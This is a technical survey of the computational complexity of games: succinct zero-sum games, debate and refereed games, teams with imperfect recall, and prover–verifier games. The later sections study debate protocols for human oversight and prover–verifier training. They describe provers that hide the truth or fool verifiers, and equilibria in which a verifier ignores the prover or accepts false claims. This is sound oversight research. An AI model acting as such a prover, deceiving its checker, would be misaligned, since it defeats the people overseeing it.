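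The polynomial-time algorithm is still far from practical. The proof sets σ to δ/12 to absorb the errors from sampling and imperfect replies. For a final error of 0.1, this raises the number of rounds from 6.24 million to about 900 million, and each round needs a sample of about 200 million rows. A tighter analysis might reduce these figures, but every draw also needs answers from the NP oracle. The methods that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis apply to NP questions in general. For a question whose proofs take T steps to check, Computational Complexity gives a bound with an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than T, but as with 3-SAT, this doesn't help at realistic sizes.

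### Removing the randomness

Nobody has shown how to approximate the value without random choices, and doing so would also prove a major result about circuits. Fortnow and colleagues showed that if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could approximate the value of every succinct game, then polynomial-size circuits could not solve some problems in EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle.

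The proof is by contradiction. If polynomial-size circuits could solve everything in EXP^NP, earlier theorems would imply that EXP^NP lies inside S2P. The deterministic algorithm would then put S2P inside P^NP, which allows only polynomial time with an NP oracle. Exponential time with an NP oracle would therefore be no more powerful than polynomial time with one, which the diagonal argument that separates P from EXP rules out.

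Li strengthened the consequence by proving that S2E, the exponential-time version of S2P, contains problems that need circuits with about 2^n/n gates, close to the most that any yes-or-no problem on n bits can need. A deterministic algorithm for approximating succinct games would place S2E inside E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n) with an NP oracle, so E^NP would contain these problems too. Chen, Li and Liang (2025) describe S2E as a randomised version of E^NP, so the two classes may differ less than their definitions suggest.

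Researchers have proved such bounds only for classes that seem slightly larger. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (Ren and Williams, 2026) proves the 2^n/n bound for exponential time with one extra bit of information for each input length and a stronger oracle, which handles proofs checked by a randomised algorithm.

This makes it hard to prove that randomness is unnecessary, but it is not evidence that randomness is needed. Hitchcock notes that known techniques turn ZPP^NP algorithms into deterministic ones if problems in E^NP require exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits can make NP queries. This lower bound is a standard hypothesis in complexity theory.

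### Additive and multiplicative error

An approximation with an additive error of 0.1 is useless when the game's value is tiny. In the number-matching game with 10,000-bit numbers, payoffs run up to about 2^10,000. Scaling them to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the value to less than 10^−3,000, so 0 is a very good additive approximation. A multiplicative approximation has to be within, say, 50% of the value, so it must at least distinguish a value of 0 from a tiny positive one.

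Making that distinction is enough to decide any statement of the form "for every y there is a z such that R(x, y, z) holds", where R is quick to check. In the corresponding game, the row player chooses y, the column player chooses z, and the column player earns 1 if R holds and 0 otherwise. If the statement is false, the row player can choose a y that no z satisfies, so the value is 0. If it is true, a column player who picks z uniformly at random succeeds against each y with probability at least 2^(-|z|), where |z| is the length of z in bits. The value is therefore positive, though it may be exponentially small.

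Statements of this form make up Π2P, the class of complements of problems in Σ2P. If some algorithm in Σ2P could approximate every value to within a constant factor below 1, Π2P would be contained in Σ2P and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider this collapse unlikely. Unless it happens, multiplicative approximation is strictly harder than additive approximation, which belongs to the second level.

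Polynomial memory is enough to solve the multiplicative version. Luby and Nisan found a parallel algorithm for a family of linear programs that includes zero-sum games with payoffs between 0 and 1. When the payoff table is written out in full, the algorithm uses polynomially many processors and takes time polynomial in the logarithm of the table's size. Fortnow and colleagues observed that applying it to an exponentially large table gives a PSPACE algorithm for succinct games. They left open whether the problem lies in the polynomial hierarchy.

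Additive and relative error differ substantially only when the value is close to zero. If the value is at least 0.1, for example, an additive error of 0.01 is a relative error of at most 10%.

### What would follow if P equalled NP

Additive approximation has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when P equals NP. Because S2P contains NP, a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated values to within 0.4 could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Conversely, if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time program could replace the oracle, and the randomness would be unnecessary because the entire polynomial hierarchy, including S2P, would collapse to P. Even then, the exact problem would be intractable, and multiplicative approximation might be hard, since its known upper bound is PSPACE.

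A similar contrast between exact and approximate values appears in games that are not succinct. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study zero-sum games that go on forever. At each stage both players move simultaneously, and their moves determine the probabilities of the next state. The payoff is the long-run average reward. They prove that approximating the value is in TFNP, the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and can be checked quickly. When the value is promised to be clearly above or clearly below a threshold, either answer has a short proof. Without that promise, comparing the value with a threshold is in PSPACE and is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, where the two quantities can agree to many decimal places.

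## What happens when players take turns or hold private information?

Allowing a small error makes one-move games much easier, because near-optimal strategies can be described by a short list of moves. This advantage disappears when the players exchange many messages. Approximating the value is then PSPACE-complete if both players see every message, and EXP-complete if the judge can talk to each player privately.

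### Taking turns in public

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied games without private information in 1981. In their model, as Feigenbaum describes it, two players with unlimited computing power take turns writing on a shared tape for polynomially many rounds. One claims that the answer to a question is "yes" and the other that it is "no". A polynomial-time judge then reads the whole transcript and picks a winner. The game decides the question if the player who is right can always win. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer called this kind of computation alternation and proved that it can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

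A logical formula gives a small example. Consider the statement that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that satisfies

(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

A defender, who claims the statement is true, picks x and z, and a challenger picks y. They move in the order the variables appear. The defender can set x to true, wait for y, and set z to the opposite of y. This satisfies all three parts whatever the challenger does, so the statement is true. If the defender had to choose z before y, the challenger could copy z and make one of the last two parts false. Deciding who wins games of this kind, with any number of variables, is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

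A computer can solve such a game, like a board game of limited length, by trying one line of play at a time. This uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

Conversely, every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a short debate. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory, including its place in the code. It has at most 2^1,000 states, so it must answer within 2^1,000 steps or loop forever. The defender claims that the program goes from its starting state to the answer "yes" in that time, and names the state it is in halfway through. The challenger picks the half that looks wrong, the defender names the middle state of that half, and they repeat this until, after 1,000 rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. If a claim is false, at least one of its halves is false, so the challenger can always pick a false half. The debate settles a computation of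 2^1,000 steps with a transcript of about a million bits.

In a game like this, one of the players can force a win, so the value is either 0 or 1. Rounding any approximation with an error below 1/2 gives the exact value.

Replacing the challenger with coin flips does not make the problem easier either. Deciding whether a player has at least a 1/2 chance of winning against random moves, a problem Papadimitriou studied, is also PSPACE-complete. Babai and Moran required a gap, with a chance of at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones. Lund and colleagues and Shamir proved that the class of problems these games can decide is still PSPACE. According to Feigenbaum, their proof gives formulas with n variables for which the chance of winning is either 1 or less than 2^(−n^ε), for any chosen ε below 1. With ε = 1/2 and 10,000 variables, for example, the chance is either 1 or less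 than 2^−100. Telling the two cases apart is in general as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Why short lists of strategies no longer help

The hard one-move games in promise-S2P also have values of 0 or 1, but they are easier than debates because a pure strategy in them is a single message rather than a table of replies.

Suppose each player writes ten messages of 100 bits. Before the last reply, the opponent could have written any of 2^1,000 message sequences. A pure strategy needs a 100-bit reply to each sequence, so there are at least 2^(100 × 2^1,000) pure strategies. The length of the list in the sparse-strategy theorem grows with the logarithm of this number, which is still exponential in the number of bits the opponent writes. For an error of 0.1, the list has more than 2^1,011 entries, and each entry is a table of at least 2^1,000 replies.

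Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that when everything is public, players always have optimal strategies that involve no randomness. A player's list of strategies therefore needs only one entry, but that entry is still an exponentially long table.

Sometimes a short program can generate the table. In the three-variable example, the defender's strategy is "set x to true, then set z to the opposite of y". If every public debate had a winning strategy with a polynomial-size program, each player could submit a program and the judge could run the two against each other. The player who is right would have a program that beats every opponent. Contests of this kind define S2P, so PSPACE would be contained in S2P and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Unless the hierarchy collapses,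 there are debates in which the player who is right has a winning strategy, but no polynomial-size program can carry one out.

### Judges who read only a few bits

Condon and colleagues proved that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by flipping O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits of the debate transcript, provided the debate has the right format. The judge always accepts a true claim if its defender plays correctly, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2. Repetition can reduce this probability.

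The proof starts from the formula game with n variables. In each round, a player writes down its replies to every line of play the opponent has proposed so far. If both players cooperate, the line they agree on gets one move longer each round, and after n rounds the judge can read it and evaluate the formula. A player who is about to lose therefore has to stall, for example by denying earlier moves, so that the players' final messages agree only on an unfinished line.

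The judge reads the last message from each player. If the two messages agree on a complete line of play, that line decides the debate. Otherwise the judge picks an earlier pair of messages at random and checks them for stalling, mainly by comparing each with the same player's last message. An honest player always replies, so with n variables the agreed line can make progress at most n − 1 times without being complete, and a player who defends a false claim can pass the check in at most n − 1 places. In a debate of g rounds, the judge wrongly accepts with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). With 100 variables and 2,003 rounds, this bound is 9.9%.

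The judge still reads a few whole messages. To reduce this to a few bits, the players write their moves in an error-correcting code. The player who claims "yes" then adds proofs showing that the original judge would have accepted, in a format where checking a few bits is likely to expose a false proof.

The coins are essential, because a judge who flips none and reads a constant number of bits of the transcript can settle only problems in P. Reading a constant number of whole messages instead lets such a judge settle exactly the problems in the polynomial hierarchy.

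This kind of debate can also be used to prove that other problems are hard to approximate. O(log n) coin flips have only polynomially many outcomes, and the verdict for each outcome depends on a constant number of bits, so a few short clauses can express it. The defender can satisfy every clause if the claim is true, but the challenger can keep a constant fraction of them unsatisfied if it is false. This makes it PSPACE-hard to approximate, within some constant factor, the number of clauses that the defender can guarantee. Condon and colleagues extend this result to an abstract version of the car game in which players take turns naming countries, each starting with the last letter of the one before. For some constant ε > 0, it is PSPACE-hard to estimate, even within a factor of n^ε, how long one player can keep the game going.

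*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a newer measure of the judge's work, motivated by human oversight. Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a deterministic judge must read to reach the right verdict. It counts bits of both the question and the transcript, and the debate can be any length. The main theorem is that the problems with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input.

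The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose the question is what a certain circuit outputs on a given input. Alice claims that the output is 0, and Bob that it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to one gate, either because its value does not follow from its two inputs or because it is the output gate and Alice has written 1 there. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice gave for that gate, and the values of the gate's two inputs. If the output really is 0, Alice can write the true values and Bob has nothing to point to. If it is 1, Alice must either make a mistake somewhere or admit that the output is 1. Naming one gate takes log(size) bits, where the logarithm is to base 2 and the size is the number of gates, so the judge reads

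log(size) + 3

bits in total. For a circuit with about a million gates this is 23 bits.

For very shallow circuits, a different debate can slightly reduce the number of bits the judge reads. The players start at the output and walk down the circuit. At each AND gate, Alice names an input that she says is 0, and at each OR gate, Bob names one that he says is 1. After the last layer, the judge compares the result with a single bit of the circuit's input. The judge reads one bit per layer and one more at the end, so a complete tree of gates with ten layers takes 11 bits instead of 13.

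Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle all of PSPACE by applying cross-examination to the judge's computation. The players first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the computation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to an error. If the original judge's circuit has m gates, the new judge reads at most log(m) + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n.

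The proof of the other direction shows that a judge who reads few bits cannot make use of a very long debate. Each bit can affect which one the judge reads next, but a judge who reads ℓ bits can read fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. The players can skip any round that the judge does not read in any run, since an honest player can imagine what the opponent would have written there and continue. If ℓ is O(log n), the remaining debate and a table of the judge's behaviour, which serves as the hint, both have polynomial length.

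The same count gives a lower bound. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, every one of them must be among the positions that the judge might read, so the judge needs at least log n queries. Randomness barely lowers this bound, and a randomised judge with an error of at most 1/3 still needs at least log n − 3 queries. This is because, for each bit that matters, there is a pair of inputs with opposite answers that differ only in that bit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one transcript that is consistent with honest play on both. A judge who doesn't read the bit must give the same verdict on both. The bound is compatible with the constant number of bits in the 1995 result, which counts only the bits the judge reads from the transcript and not those read from the input.

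Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. This is the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. The upper bound depends on the judge, and is 43 queries if the original judge's circuit has n² gates. Proving a much higher lower bound would be difficult because it would also prove a lower bound on circuit size. If some problem in NP required log n + 6 queries, it would need circuits with at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound they cite is about 5n.

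These formats save the judge time, but the players have at least as much work as before. Alice has to write out the entire computation, and a player with limited computing power still has to find winning moves in a game that is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Private messages

In the three-variable game, suppose the defender has to write z without seeing y. The defender's best strategy is to set x to true and flip a coin for z, which wins half the time. The challenger can hold the defender to one half by choosing y at random. The value therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, and both players now need to randomise.

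When the defender can see y, a computer can solve the game by trying every line of play, because it can work out the best z for each value of y separately. This no longer works if y is hidden from the defender, because the same z has to serve for both values and the computer must consider them together.

Linear programming can do this if each player has perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have seen and done. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) credits the method to work by Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel in the 1990s. A player with perfect recall can randomise afresh at each decision instead of choosing a complete plan at the start. The linear program then needs at most about one unknown for each position in the game, rather than one for each pure strategy. A game with polynomially many messages has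 exponentially many positions, so the method takes exponential time.

In a refereed game with private messages, the judge decides what each player learns about the other's moves. Feigenbaum and colleagues' EXP-completeness result for exact values covers these games if both players have perfect recall. Feigenbaum and colleagues left open whether a gap would make the problem easier, as it does in one-move games. Feige and Kilian answered this in 1997, and Kol and Raz (2014) summarise the result in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. One-round games, in which the judge asks each player a question and gets a reply, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the class is EXP, even though the judge must be right with high probability.

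In the circuit-evaluation game, the gap was tiny because there could be just one false claim among exponentially many wires. Feige and Kilian avoided this with arithmetisation, which turns a long table of values into a polynomial. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that Lund and colleagues had developed the technique for proofs with a single prover. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable can agree at no more than 100 points. If the judge picks one of 10,007 points at random, there is therefore at least a 99% chance that a false polynomial differs from the true one at that point. An error in one entry of the table changes the encoded version almost everywhere, so the judge can find it with a few random questions.

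A later construction by Kol and Raz helps explain why the number of rounds matters. For a circuit with s gates and d layers, it gives an r-round game in which the players and the judge exchange about d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a power of log s. A problem in PSPACE corresponds to a circuit with exponentially many gates but only polynomially many layers, so one round is enough. A problem in EXP may need exponentially many layers. For a circuit with 2^1,000 layers, d^(1/r) is 2^1,000 with one round, 2^100 with ten, and about 1,000 with a hundred.

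The extra power also depends on the judge keeping secrets. If the judge's messages are just random bits and it uses no other randomness, its questions to one player cannot depend on what the other has said, so it could finish with one player before starting with the other. Gutoski and Wu (2010) proved in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* that games played in this order can decide only problems in PSPACE, however many messages each player exchanges with the judge. So unless PSPACE equals EXP, the judge needs to go back and forth between the players to get the extra power, asking one about things it has learned from the other. With a single prover, however, a judge who sends only random bits is as powerful as one who keeps secrets.

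*Toward a general theory of quantum games* shows that the class for the many-round case is still EXP when the players and the judge can exchange quantum messages.

### Teams and players who forget

The problem becomes harder again if a player can't remember its earlier messages. A player with imperfect recall is like a team whose members can't talk to each other, because it must base each answer on only part of what has happened.

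Ann and Ben play as a team. A judge gives each of them a private bit, and they win if their replies differ when both bits are 1 and match in the other three cases. A single player who saw both bits would always win. But Ann and Ben each see only their own bit, so a strategy for the team fixes each player's reply to 0 and reply to 1. To win all three matching cases, all four replies must be the same, and then the team loses when both bits are 1. They can therefore win in at most three of the four cases. To find their best strategy, a computer has to consider whole tables of replies, since a choice that helps in one case can hurt in another.

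Li and colleagues describe a version of the formula game in which several teammates choose values for variables, and each sees only some of the opponents' choices. Deciding whether the team can always win is NEXP-complete, whereas the same problem for the ordinary formula game is PSPACE-complete.

Feigenbaum and colleagues found the same class in refereed games. If only the player who claims "yes" has imperfect recall, the judge can settle exactly the problems in NEXP. If only the player who claims "no" does, the class is coNEXP, which contains the problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs. Both results hold with or without a gap.

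A player who forgets is weaker, but it lets the judge settle harder problems because it can't adapt its later answers to its earlier ones. The judge can treat it as a fixed, exponentially long proof and look up entries at random. A player with a good memory could change its answers to suit each new question.

A mixed strategy can have doubly exponential size, as Feigenbaum notes. But when there is a gap, the sparse-strategy theorem guarantees a near-optimal list of only exponentially many strategies, each an exponentially long table. This list can serve as a proof in NEXP, because an exponential-time algorithm can find the best response for an opponent who remembers everything.

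When both sides have imperfect recall, the exact complexity class is unknown. It contains EXP^NP and lies within both Σ2EXP and Π2EXP, the exponential-time versions of Σ2P and Π2P. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits these bounds to Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor.

All this depends on teammates being unable to coordinate their answers after receiving their questions. Suppose Ann and Ben had a pair of devices that together always produced winning replies, while each device on its own gave 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever bit the other player was sent. Neither could then use the devices to send the other a message, and strategies with this property are called no-signalling. Gutoski proved that if both teams can use any no-signalling strategy, one-round games between teams of two can settle only problems in PSPACE. With ordinary teammates,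 even one team of two with no opposing team can settle every problem in NEXP in a single round.

### A constant number of turns

The table shows the classes for games with a constant gap. A turn is one message between the judge and each player, so a round of questions and answers takes two turns.

| What the players see | Length | Recall | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before they move | One message from each player | Not relevant | A randomised version of S2P |
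| Everything | Polynomially many rounds | Perfect | PSPACE |
| Only their own messages with the judge | One round | Perfect | PSPACE |
| Only their own messages, and the judge finishes with one player first | Polynomially many rounds | Perfect | PSPACE |
| Only their own messages with the judge | A constant number of turns, three or more | Perfect | At least PSPACE, at most EXP |
| Only their own messages with the judge | Polynomially many rounds | Perfect | EXP |
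| Only their own messages with the judge | Polynomially many rounds | Imperfect for the "yes" player | NEXP |
| Only their own messages with the judge | Polynomially many rounds | Imperfect for the "no" player | coNEXP |
| Only their own messages with the judge | Polynomially many rounds | Imperfect for both | At least EXP^NP, at most Σ2EXP ∩ Π2EXP |

Without a gap, the complexity class in the first row and in every row with private messages and perfect recall becomes EXP, because comparing the exact value with a threshold is EXP-complete even when each player makes a single move.

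The case of three or more turns still appears to be open. Gutoski called it an open question, and *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, still lists the question of whether the class is PSPACE for every constant number of turns. The known methods do not settle it in either direction. The construction by Kol and Raz would need exponentially long messages to handle all of EXP in a constant number of rounds. The PSPACE algorithm of Gutoski and Wu requires the judge to finish with one player before turning to the other, but with three turns the judge can already use one player's answer to choose its next question to the other.

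## What changes when the verifier is also a player?

In the games so far, the rules fixed the judge's behavior. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier is also a player and has to learn which arguments to accept. The game is not zero-sum, so the minmax theorem no longer applies, and it can matter who commits to a strategy first.

### The rules

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, defined the game for yes-or-no questions. An input x arrives at random, and its correct label is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The prover sees x and sends a message z. The verifier sees x and z and accepts with some probability v(x, z). Each player tries to minimise an average loss:

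- The verifier's loss is −log v(x, z) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − v(x, z)) when it is 0.
- The prover's loss is −log v(x, z) whatever the label is.

On true claims the two losses are identical, so the players cooperate. On false claims the prover gains from acceptance and the verifier loses.

The goal is a verifier that is complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can get it to accept every true claim, and sound if no prover can get it to accept a false one. The verifier's power is limited, for example to circuits below a certain size, while the prover can use any rule for choosing messages. Anil and colleagues assume that at least one deterministic verifier within this limit is complete and sound, and ask whether the equilibria of the game lead to such a verifier.

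### Who commits first

The effect of making the verifier a player depends on the order in which the prover picks a strategy, the verifier picks a strategy, and the input appears. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium if one player commits first and the other best-responds, and a Nash equilibrium if they choose simultaneously. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight possible orders.

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
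|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, input | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, input, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then input | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, input | No | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Any order in which the input appears before the verifier chooses (four orders) | No | No | The verifier picks a constant answer that happens to be right |

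When the prover commits first, it does best by hiding the truth. Suppose the input is a single random bit that the verifier cannot see, and the prover can either reveal it or always send the same blank message. If the prover reveals the bit, the verifier learns to reject every 0, and the prover's loss is −log 0, which is infinite. If it always sends the blank message, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is log 2.

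When the verifier commits first, it can adopt a sound rule and leave the prover to respond. The prover can't get false claims accepted, so it can gain only by supplying good proofs of true ones. This argument compares losses on true and false claims separately. With the logarithmic loss, rejecting even one false claim with certainty makes the prover's total loss infinite, so the prover would have no reason to help with the true ones. Anil and colleagues smoothed the verifier's outputs during training to avoid such degenerate cases.

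If the players choose their strategies simultaneously, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores all messages. The prover has no reason to send useful messages because the verifier won't use them, and the verifier has no reason to listen because the messages are noise.

These theorems describe exact equilibria. Anil and colleagues warn that players' behaviour near an equilibrium is less well understood, and that deploying a system before it reaches equilibrium could have unexpected results.

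### Verifiers that sometimes make mistakes

A protocol that never accepts a false claim can handle only problems in NP, because the record of any conversation that ends in acceptance is a proof. Interactive proofs get their extra power from allowing a small chance of accepting a false claim. Suppose a prover claims that two drinks taste different, and the verifier can't tell them apart. The verifier secretly pours one of them and asks the prover which it is. If the drinks are the same, the prover guesses correctly half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

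*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore uses a weaker standard. Let C be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting a true claim when the prover follows the protocol, and let S be its highest probability of accepting a false claim from any prover. The protocol is valid if C + S < 1, which means the verifier is more likely to accept every true claim than any false one. A verifier that ignores the claim and flips a coin has C + S = 1.

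Hammond and Adam-Day proved that equilibria no longer correspond to valid protocols under this standard, even when the verifier commits first. A valid protocol may not be an equilibrium. In their example, the verifier accepts a certain false claim with probability 3/8, and the prover can raise this to 5/8 by changing its message. The protocol would still be valid, but it isn't an equilibrium because the prover has a reason to deviate.

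An equilibrium may also fail to be valid, because the losses are averages and a verifier can do well on average while getting rare inputs badly wrong. In the example below, the prover's messages have no effect. The verifier can run only one of three tests, which it picks at random.

| Input | Frequency | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Acceptance with the lowest average loss | Acceptance if tests 2 and 3 are equally likely |
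|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 24.5% | Accept | Reject | Accept | 98% | 50% |
| B (true) | 24.5% | Accept | Accept | Reject | 98% | 50% |
| C (true) | 0.5% | Reject | Accept | Accept | 4% | 100% |
| D (false) | 50% | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0% | 0% |
| E (false) | 0.5% | Accept | Reject | Reject | 96% | 0% |

The verifier minimises its average loss by running test 1 with probability 0.96 and tests 2 and 3 with probability 0.02 each. It then accepts the false input E far more often than the true input C. Running tests 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each gives a valid protocol, but the average loss is much higher because A and B are so common.

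Hammond and Adam-Day fix this by replacing the averages with worst cases. In their protocol, nip, the verifier minimises C + S and the prover minimises C − S. They proved that a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier committing first. The approximation can be loose, as the verifier's loss can be anything below 1.

The verifier in nip can also ask questions over many rounds. This raises the power of the protocol from NP to PSPACE, the same class as debate. With two provers who can't communicate during questioning, the protocol's power rises to NEXP.

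Such an equilibrium is harder to reach than to define. A finite set of training examples may not include the worst input, so Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails. Training also has to account for how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier's strategy. The standard gradient method for this uses the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for each of the prover's parameters, which would have 10^18 entries for a prover with a billion parameters. Anil and colleagues avoided this computation by searching for Nash equilibria and then checking whether the verifier could withstand a stronger prover.

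### How hard each player's choice is

Suppose the verifier is a fixed circuit that reads one message. The prover's best response is a message that makes the circuit output 1, if there is one. Any circuit could be the verifier, so finding a best response is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

Computing the prover's best response is NP-hard even when the verifier is complete and sound. Suppose the input is a logical formula, the prover's message assigns true or false to each variable, and the verifier accepts if the assignment satisfies the formula. A prover that always best-responds must then find a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula. An NP oracle is enough for this task. If the verifier asks questions over many rounds, best-responding can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

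The same difficulty can hide a verifier's flaws, because a message that fools the verifier may exist but be too hard for the current prover to find. Anil and colleagues note that their tests, which searched directly for messages the verifier would accept, could not rule this out.

Choosing the verifier is harder still. Suppose the trainer has a list of labelled inputs and a network V(u, x, z) with adjustable parameters u, where x is the input and z is the prover's message. The trainer wants parameters u, and one message for each true input, such that the verifier accepts every true input with its message and rejects every false input with every possible message. This is a "there is … such that for every …" statement, so the problem belongs to Σ2P.

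This problem is also as hard as any problem in Σ2P. Any statement of the form "there is a u such that R(u, z) holds for every z", where R is quick to check, can be turned into a game with one true input and one false input. The verifier accepts every message on the true input. On the false input, a verifier with parameters u accepts message z exactly when R(u, z) fails. Parameters that no prover can exploit exist if and only if the statement is true.

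This hardness proof requires the network's architecture to be fixed in advance. If the verifier can be any circuit up to a certain size, the problem is still in Σ2P, but the proof fails because a small circuit could memorise the two labels. If the verifier has to work on every input instead of a given list, the condition becomes "there is a verifier such that for every true input there is an accepted message", which adds another quantifier alternation.

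Randomising can make the verifier's problem easier. In the two-input example, suppose the verifier draws u at random after the prover has chosen z. The contest over the false input is then a one-move zero-sum game, and approximating its value is in promise-S2P.

### Equilibria of succinct games in general

Both players' tasks are special cases of problems that Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied for all circuit games. They varied the number of players, the number of moves and the permitted error. The table shows their results for two players with exponentially many moves each, and for many players with two moves each. P^#P is polynomial time with an oracle that counts the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. BPP is polynomial time with random choices and a small chance of error. MA is the version of NP in which the checker may use randomness.

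| Task | Two players, exact | Two players, constant error | Many players, exponentially small error | Many players, constant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed equilibrium | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P^#P-complete | BPP-complete |
| Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | Σ2P-complete | Σ2P-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an equilibrium | EXP-hard, at most NEXP | S2P-hard, at most Σ2P | P^#P-hard, at most NP^#P | BPP-hard, at most MA |
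| Decide whether some equilibrium meets given payoff targets | At most NEXP | At most Σ2P | At most NP^#P | At most MA |

The upper bounds for finding an equilibrium refer to the search versions of these classes. The bounds for payoff targets come from guessing a suitable equilibrium and checking it.

Checking an equilibrium in a two-player game is hard because there are many possible deviations. When there are many players with two moves each, there are few deviations to check, but computing a player's expected payoff can mean averaging over exponentially many combinations of the others' moves. To show this, Schoenebeck and Vadhan let one player choose between a payoff of 1/2 and the output of a circuit whose input bits are the other players' moves. Those players are paired up in games of matching pennies, where in equilibrium each picks either move with probability 1/2. Choosing the circuit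 is then the better option exactly when it outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. If a small constant error is allowed, the checker can estimate the average by sampling.

Pure equilibria pose a harder problem because they may not exist. The hardness proof again starts from a statement of the form "there is an x such that R(x, y) holds for every y". Player 1 submits an x or passes, and player 2 submits a y or passes. If both submit, player 1 wins if R(x, y) holds. If both pass, player 2 wins, and if only one passes, player 1 wins.

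If some x works against every y, player 1 is certain to win by submitting it, and player 2 cannot improve by switching. Otherwise the loser can always win by switching, so no pair of moves is stable. The game is zero-sum and each switch gains a full point, so allowing any error below 1 makes no difference. If two AI systems must each choose a single fixed message, it can therefore be Σ2P-hard to determine whether a stable pair of messages exists.

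Payoff targets matter in prover–verifier games because some equilibria are useless. In one equilibrium, the verifier ignores all messages, so a trainer wants to know whether there is another in which the verifier is accurate. Gilboa and Zemel, and later Conitzer and Sandholm, showed that deciding whether some equilibrium meets given payoff targets is NP-complete, even for two-player games whose payoff tables are written out in full.

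Exact equilibria of two-player circuit games are EXP-hard to find because zero-sum games are a special case, but that proof depends on extremely small differences in payoff. Schoenebeck and Vadhan showed that with six players, the problem is still EXP-hard if an exponentially small error is allowed. Three of the players evaluate the gates of an exponentially large circuit. Each of the other three is paired with one evaluator and gains if that evaluator neglects any gate, so the evaluators must choose all the gates with almost equal probability.

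### Why a written-out table makes the problem easier

No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium in a two-player game that is not zero-sum, even when the payoff table is written out in full. The problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD.

The standard PPAD problem involves a huge number of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a short program lists the neighbours of any point. One point has an arrow going out and none coming in. The path from it must end somewhere, because there are finitely many points and the path can't loop back on itself. The task is to find the end of this path or of any other. Following the arrows always works but may take exponentially many steps.

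As Schoenebeck and Vadhan recount, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and Chen and Deng extended this to two. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete even if the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. If the error is constant, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an equilibrium by searching short lists of moves in time n^O(log n), slightly more than polynomial.

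A PPAD problem always has a solution, and any proposed solution is quick to check, which limits how hard the problem can be. If finding a solution were NP-hard, "no" answers to NP problems would have short proofs too, so NP would equal coNP.

Succinct games lack this protection. To show this, Schoenebeck and Vadhan start from a zero-sum game whose value is either 1 or −1, where deciding which is as hard as any problem in promise-S2P. They give player 1 an extra move that guarantees a payoff of 0. In every equilibrium with error below 1/4, player 1 uses this move less than half the time if the original game's value is 1, and at least half the time if it is −1. Finding any such equilibrium therefore reveals the value.

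S2P contains NP, so finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player circuit game is NP-hard. This problem can't be in PPAD unless NP equals coNP. The short lists of moves still exist in these games, but checking them is coNP-complete, whereas with a written-out table one can try every deviation.

### Do weaker solution concepts help?

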